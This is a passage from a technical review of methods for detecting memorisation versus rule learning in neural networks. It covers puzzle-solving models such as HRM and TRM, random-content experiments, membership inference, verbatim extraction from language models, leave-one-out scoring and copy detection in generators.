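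The design of the system largely explains the zero, so the result doesn't prove memorisation. TRM follows HRM's procedure, in which the worked examples of an evaluation puzzle are part of the training data, and the network receives only a new grid and the puzzle's identifier at test time. Without the identifier, the input doesn't specify which puzzle's rule to apply, so even a network that had learned every rule perfectly would fail. The result does show that this network can't solve a new puzzle just from being given its examples at test time. It must first be trained to associate a rule with the puzzle's identifier.

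### When a correct rule has a limited range

A model that fails on changed problems may have learned a correct method that works only up to a certain size, rather than memorised its training problems. Ye and colleagues proved such a limit for a simplified transformer that decides whether points in a graph are connected. Each layer can triple the length of the paths the network can follow, so a network with L layers can handle paths of up to 3ᴸ steps. The proof that it can go no further assumes that no weight is negative. In their experiments, two-layer networks were more than 99% accurate on connected points up to 9 steps apart and unreliable beyond that. With three layers, the limit was 27 steps.

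A network that fails at 10 steps may therefore be using a valid procedure but have too few layers to finish it. But too few layers can't explain the failure on two chains of ten points, because no path in those graphs is longer than nine steps. It doesn't explain the BERT results either, because the network trained on answers-first problems solved 99.0% of them at depth 6 but only 66.9% of rules-first problems at depth 1.

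Several checks help to separate a limited range from a shortcut:

1. Include changed problems that are no larger or deeper than the training problems. A limit on size can't explain failures on these.
2. Plot accuracy against size. A correct method with a limited range should be accurate up to some point and then fail, and the point should move if the network has more layers.
3. Allow more computation, if the design permits it. Extra rounds helped Glass and colleagues' Sudoku network, for example.
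4. Train a second copy of the network on the changed problems. If it solves them, the design has enough capacity, and the first network's failure came from what it learned.

A model that fails these checks has not learned a rule that is valid for the whole task, but it has not necessarily memorised training problems. BERT was nearly perfect on logic problems from one source, including new ones. Its accuracy on the new problems could come from a shortcut, but not from stored answers to individual problems.

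## Testing for memorisation directly

If a network has stored an answer that its general method would also have produced, an evaluator can't detect this from accuracy and has to test for it in other ways.

| Method | What a positive result shows | Cost | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random content | The network stores details of single problems | One new training run | The network has to store random content but may not store anything else |
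| Membership inference | The network's outputs differ between training problems and new ones | From one query per problem to more than a hundred training runs | The two sets of problems may differ in some other way |
| Verbatim recall | The network can reproduce its training text | Many queries, and access to the training data | Common phrases look like recall |
| Removing examples | Some answers depend on particular training problems | Hundreds or thousands of training runs | Similar problems left in the training set hide the effect |
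| Distance to training data | A generator produces copies | No training, but a set of held-out examples | An average hides a few copies |

### Random content

So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, used random content to track memorisation in a task from genetics. They gave small transformers two strings of five DNA letters and trained them to fill in a 6×6 table of scores for aligning the strings, following a method called Needleman–Wunsch. The first row and column are the same in every table. Every other cell holds the largest of three numbers:

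- the score diagonally up and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't
- the score above, minus 5
- the score to the left, minus 5

So and colleagues counted a table as correct only if every cell was right. They also attached a suffix of four random bits to each table and kept it fixed throughout training. The suffix cannot be predicted from the DNA letters, so a network that has not memorised it has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing it.

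With few training examples, the networks learned the tables and the suffixes at a similar pace, and accuracy on new tables stayed low, as expected if the networks were memorising examples. With more examples, the networks learned the tables before the suffixes, although a table is much longer than a suffix. Accuracy became high on both training and new tables, and recall of the suffixes then kept rising.

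Memorisation therefore continued after the train-test gap on the tables had closed. The gap could not show this because it was measured from accuracy on the tables alone. If So and colleagues had also required the suffix to be correct, test accuracy could not have risen much above 6%, and the gap would have grown towards 94 points.

The result does not show that the networks recalled the tables. Training penalises a wrong suffix, and a network can avoid that penalty only by storing the suffix. Once a network can compute the tables, storing them too would do little to reduce its training loss. The networks also fit the long tables before the short suffixes, which suggests computation, since recall would probably not produce that order. For this reason, So and colleagues present the suffix as a reference for memorisation, not as a calibrated measure of how much of each table the networks stored.

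Early in training, accuracy on the training tables roughly equalled accuracy on new tables plus recall of the suffixes. This suggests the networks were learning part of the rule and storing individual examples at the same time.

To estimate the share of suffixes a network has stored, an evaluator should allow for lucky guesses:

share stored = (suffix accuracy − 1/16) / (1 − 1/16)

If the network guesses the suffixes it has not stored, a suffix accuracy of 50% means that it has stored about 47% of them. However, storing the suffixes uses some of the network's capacity and may change how it learns the main task. The extra output layer that Becker and colleagues used to predict random labels avoids this problem because it does not affect the rest of the training.

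### Wrong answers

Wrong training answers are also random content, and they show how a network can both recall and calculate on the same problem. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. By the end of training, the network gave nearly all the training answers, including the 2,000 wrong ones, and was nearly perfect on new additions. As in the experiments of Doshi and colleagues, the gap was close to zero partly because the test answers were all correct.

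The network learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers. By step 4,000, it gave the correct sum for almost all of the 2,000 altered problems, although it had never seen those sums as answers. It began to give the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

The network also kept calculating after it had memorised the altered problems. Du and colleagues read a provisional answer from each layer by applying the network's final output step early. They looked at the first digit because a network given the correct first digit completed the rest of the sum almost perfectly. On the altered problems, an intermediate layer had the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. At the final layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%, so the network had worked out at least part of the correct sum before replacing it with the memorised answer.

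A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer a new question of this kind, a network must first identify the mentor. The network also partly relied on this step to recall memorised wrong answers, although recall does not require it in principle. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the network's internal state, it became worse at giving those answers, though the effect was smaller than on new questions.

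A network that recalls the answer to a training problem may therefore also be able to compute it. These experiments used small networks and altered at most 10% of the answers. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse at high enough error rates. The experiments don't show how many correct answers a network stores, since it can learn to compute those instead.

### Membership inference and the gap

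The simplest form of membership inference guesses that a problem was in the training set whenever the network answers correctly. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, credit it to Yeom and colleagues (2018) and call it the gap attack, because its success depends only on the gap:

1. Take equal numbers of training problems and new problems.
2. On a training problem, the guess is right if the network answers correctly. The probability of this is the training accuracy.
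3. On a new problem, the guess is right if the network answers wrongly. The probability of this is 1 minus the test accuracy.
4. The overall success rate is the average of the two:

(training accuracy + 1 − test accuracy) / 2 = 1/2 + gap/2

The attack would be right 52.2% of the time on Glass and colleagues' preferred Sudoku network, which has a gap of 4.4 points, and 72.2% of the time on their version with a gap of 44.3 points. As *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) points out, the attack needs only one query for each problem.

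*Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020) proves that an attacker who knows only a model's training and test accuracy and the share of candidates that were in the training set can't do better than a simple rule based on those three numbers. If that share is small, the best rule may be to answer "no" for every candidate. For example, if 1% of the candidate puzzles were in the training set of Glass and colleagues' preferred network, the gap attack would be right only 9.7% of the time, whereas always answering "no" would be right 99% of the time.

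The gap attack only restates the gap on another scale, so a membership test adds information only if it does better. It can do so by using the network's confidence as well as its answer, or by querying altered copies of a problem. Choquette-Choo and colleagues identified training images better than the gap attack by using a classifier's answers to rotated or shifted versions of each image. A similar test for Sudoku could count how many relabelled versions of each puzzle a network solves, then compare the counts for training puzzles and new ones.

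Networks with similar gaps can differ in how much they reveal about which examples they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists four networks with gaps between 10.2 and 10.9 points. The gap attack would be right about 55% of the time on each. A stronger attack, which first trains imitation networks to learn how outputs differ between training examples and new ones, was right 56% to 63% of the time.

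### Identifiable examples in models that generalise well

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, showed that an attacker could identify some training examples even when a network was not overfitted. Their test compares the network with others that never saw the example:

1. Train a set of reference networks on similar data without the example.
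2. Measure each reference network's loss on the example.
3. Measure the loss of the network under test.
4. Conclude that the example was in its training set if its loss is lower than almost all of the reference losses.

The researchers selected 16 images from a set of 20,000 handwritten digits. Each had few similar images in the set and so was likely to have a distinctive effect on training. They then trained 100 networks on 10,000 images each, with each of the 16 images in exactly half of the training sets. With a threshold of 1%, the test detected 73.9% of the cases in which a network had been trained on one of the 16 images, and 93.4% of its positive results were correct. A much stricter threshold gave no false alarms and detected 24.4% of these cases.

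The test was less reliable than its threshold implies. A 1% threshold should give about 8 false alarms in the 800 cases where the image was absent, but there were 42. The 93.4% also depends on half the networks having trained on each image. If only one network in a hundred had, about 12% of positive results would be correct at the same error rates. On an income data set and a cancer data set, the test detected only 5.2% and 3.2% of cases at the same threshold, even for records chosen as vulnerable.

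The 16 images are 0.08% of the candidates, so memorising them would barely affect an average. Long and colleagues did not test the other images, so their result does not show that those were safe. They avoided images with close neighbours because training on a similar image can affect a network in the same way as training on the target. For the same reason, this kind of test can easily miss recall of solutions that many training problems share.

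### Stronger attacks on language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran a strong attack on language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. The attack trains 128 reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of text, so about half of them have trained on any given text. It compares the tested model's loss on that text with the losses of the reference models that trained on it and those that didn't, then scores how likely the text is to have been in the tested model's training set. They trained more than 4,000 reference models for the whole study.

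The attack's success was measured by AUC, the probability that it scores a random training text higher than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. For models trained once on the amount of text usually recommended for their size, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. These models therefore retained some trace of their training texts, but it was usually too weak to judge confidently whether a particular text had been in the training data.

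Repeating the training data made the attack more successful. Against a model with 44 million weights, the attack had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through the training text. When Hayes and colleagues trained the model twice on half as much text, the AUC was 0.744. For a larger model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Recursive Sudoku networks often train on the same 1,000 puzzles and their altered copies for tens of thousands of epochs, so the results for a single pass probably understate how easily an attacker could identify their training puzzles.

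An attack can succeed by detecting a slight effect of training on a text, even if the model can't readily reproduce that text. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest attack scores for one model, 713 were in its training set. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the easiest training text, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating those 50 tokens.

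Hayes and colleagues also warn that many earlier studies, which reported AUCs of around 0.8, used texts written after a model's training data ended as their examples of unseen text. An attack can do well on such a comparison just by detecting differences between older and newer writing. A membership test on puzzles should likewise compare training and test puzzles from the same source and of the same difficulty.

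### Verbatim recall

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered more than 600 passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, although the model's average loss was only about 10% lower on training text than on test text. A small number of passages had unusually low losses that could not be seen in the average.

To tell memorised passages apart from common phrases, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a training passage into an opening and an ending. They count the passage as memorised only if the ending is likely after its own opening and this ratio is high:

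probability of the ending after its own opening / average probability of the ending after random openings

Suppose a model gives an ending a probability of 80% after the opening it originally followed. If the ending's average probability after random openings is 40%, the ratio is only 2, and the ending is probably common. If the average is 0.01%, the ratio is 8,000, which links the ending closely to its original opening.

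Tiwari and colleagues applied the test to the largest Llama and OPT models they studied. Of the sequences that a simple test of verbatim recall would have labelled as memorised, between 55% and 90% failed their test. Even in a collection of sequences that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% were common in this sense. The method needs no retraining. In a check on 50 passages, its results had a correlation of 0.71 with leave-one-out scores from retrained models.

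However, the model may still have memorised a common ending. When Tiwari and colleagues retrained models without a passage, they left other occurrences of its ending in the training data, because they wanted to measure recall linked to one opening. Their definition therefore counts a phrase learned from 500 different articles as common, not memorised, whereas a Sudoku network that learned a grid from 500 different puzzles would clearly be recalling a solution. This makes the test better suited to questions of privacy and copyright than to questions of rule learning.

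An ordinary Sudoku has only one solution, so a network that recalls the grid gives the same answer as one that works it out. An evaluator could test for recall by erasing given digits until several grids fit, then recording how often the network returns the original solution. If it does so more often for training puzzles than for new ones, it is probably recalling the training solutions. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence against memorisation, because a network trained only on puzzles with one solution may fail on ambiguous ones whether or not it has memorised anything.

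### Removing examples

Measuring leave-one-out scores by retraining without each example in turn takes a great deal of compute. Feldman and Zhang estimate that it would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1.

They reduced this to a few thousand by using every network to help score every example:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
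2. Repeat this thousands of times with a new random draw each time.
3. For each example, find the average accuracy on it of the networks that trained on it.
4. Subtract the average accuracy on it of the networks that did not.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on each of their two smaller image datasets and 2,000 on ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 train on any given example and 1,200 do not. If 95% of the first group and 25% of the second classify the example correctly, its score is the difference, 0.70. The standard error of a score is at most about 0.017 with 4,000 networks and 0.024 with 2,000.

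These scores come from networks trained on 70% of the data. An example may matter more in a smaller training set, where fewer similar ones remain, so the scores could be somewhat higher than they would be for the full set. They also measure the effect of a training method rather than one particular network. To save computation, Feldman and Zhang tried training one full network and then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This failed completely to detect memorised examples, which suggests that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers.

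Removing single examples also misses content that many problems share, such as a common solution. The remedy is to remove all the problems that share it together:

1. Group problems that share a solution or template, including symmetric versions.
2. Train each network on a random selection of whole groups.
3. For each group, compare networks that trained on it with networks that did not.
4. Score both on new problems from that group, so that stored answers to single problems don't affect the result.

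Gao and Huang's 4×4 Sudoku experiment is a simple version of this, with one fixed set of grids left out of training. Both test sets contained only new puzzles, so removing single puzzles from training would have revealed almost none of the difference they found between familiar and held-out grids.

Removing a group can also take away examples that a network needs to learn the rule. If every addition problem that needs a carry is in one group, a network trained without that group can't learn to carry, and its failure would not show that the other networks had relied on recall. The remaining groups should therefore include examples of every technique needed to solve the removed problems. The evaluator must also know which problems are related. If nobody has noticed a symmetry between problems, the content they share will go undetected, as it does with a random split.

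### Distance to training data

For a network that generates puzzles or images, an evaluator can look for copies by measuring how far each output is from its nearest training example and comparing this with the same distance for held-out examples. Suppose a network generates levels for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, and its levels differ from the nearest training level by a median of 12 cells. The network could be inventing new levels or making small changes to old ones. If held-out levels also differ from the nearest training level by a median of 12 cells, the generated levels are typically no closer to the training set than new levels should be.

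An equal median does not rule out some copying, because the median would hardly change if 2% of the generated levels were exact copies. The evaluator should also look at the smallest distances and treat rotations and reflections of a level as the same level, since a rotated copy may differ from its original in many cells.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, turn the comparison with held-out examples into a statistical test for image generators:

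1. Collect samples from the generator, its training images and an equal number of held-out images.
2. Compute a measure of how much closer the samples are to the training images than to the held-out ones.
3. Mix the two sets of real images, divide them at random into two new sets of the same size, and compute the measure again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the original one.

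With B random divisions and k such results, the p-value is:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Majhi and Bagchi used 199 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.005. The test is exact if the held-out images are a random sample from the same source as the training images.

The meaning of a positive result depends on the measure. The researchers tested 4 generators that copied heavily and 24 that copied almost nothing. One measure was the share of samples whose nearest real image was a training image. It flagged all 4 copiers, but also 7 of the other 24. Those 7 results were real effects rather than statistical errors, because an overfitted generator can produce samples slightly closer to its training images without copying any of them. A second measure counted only samples that were nearly identical to a real image. It flagged all 4 copiers and none of the other 24.

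Measures restricted to near-copies were also more sensitive. When Majhi and Bagchi planted copies among the 500 samples from a generator that copied nothing, these measures reliably detected the copying with 10 copies, whereas the nearest-image measure needed 50.

Copying depended heavily on the size of the training set. A generator trained on 200 images produced 401 near-copies in 500 samples, while one trained on 50,000 images produced none.

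### Looking inside HRM

None of these tests shows how a network arrives at an answer. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) examined this by changing HRM's internal states while it worked on Sudokus and mazes.

On Sudoku, HRM improves its answer gradually over 16 rounds, and its slow module holds most of the developing solution. When Rodrigues and Kang stopped that module from updating near the start, the share of correct cells fell by 9.1 percentage points. Stopping it halfway had much less effect, because the solution was nearly complete by then. When they replaced the module's state with one from another puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle and even changed some of the given digits.

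On mazes, most of the route appeared in the first round and changed little afterwards. The fast module carried more of the unfinished path, while the slow module mattered most for the final output. HRM therefore divides the work between its modules differently depending on the task.

Rodrigues and Kang also looked for signs of the rules of Sudoku in HRM's internal states, using simple classifiers called probes. A probe predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the rule for its row. But removing the information that the probe relied on changed HRM's performance no more than removing something at random. Finding information about a rule in the network is therefore not enough to show that the network uses it.

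They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal state into many separate features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4 points. The computation seems to be spread widely across the network, or at least these methods did not find a small part that carried it out.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM repeatedly refines a solution specific to each puzzle. On Sudoku, this is evidence against a lookup that retrieves the whole answer at once, but a network could still rely on recall by gradually moving a draft towards grids it has stored. Repeating the experiments on puzzles with familiar and unfamiliar solutions would help distinguish that kind of recall from a general method.
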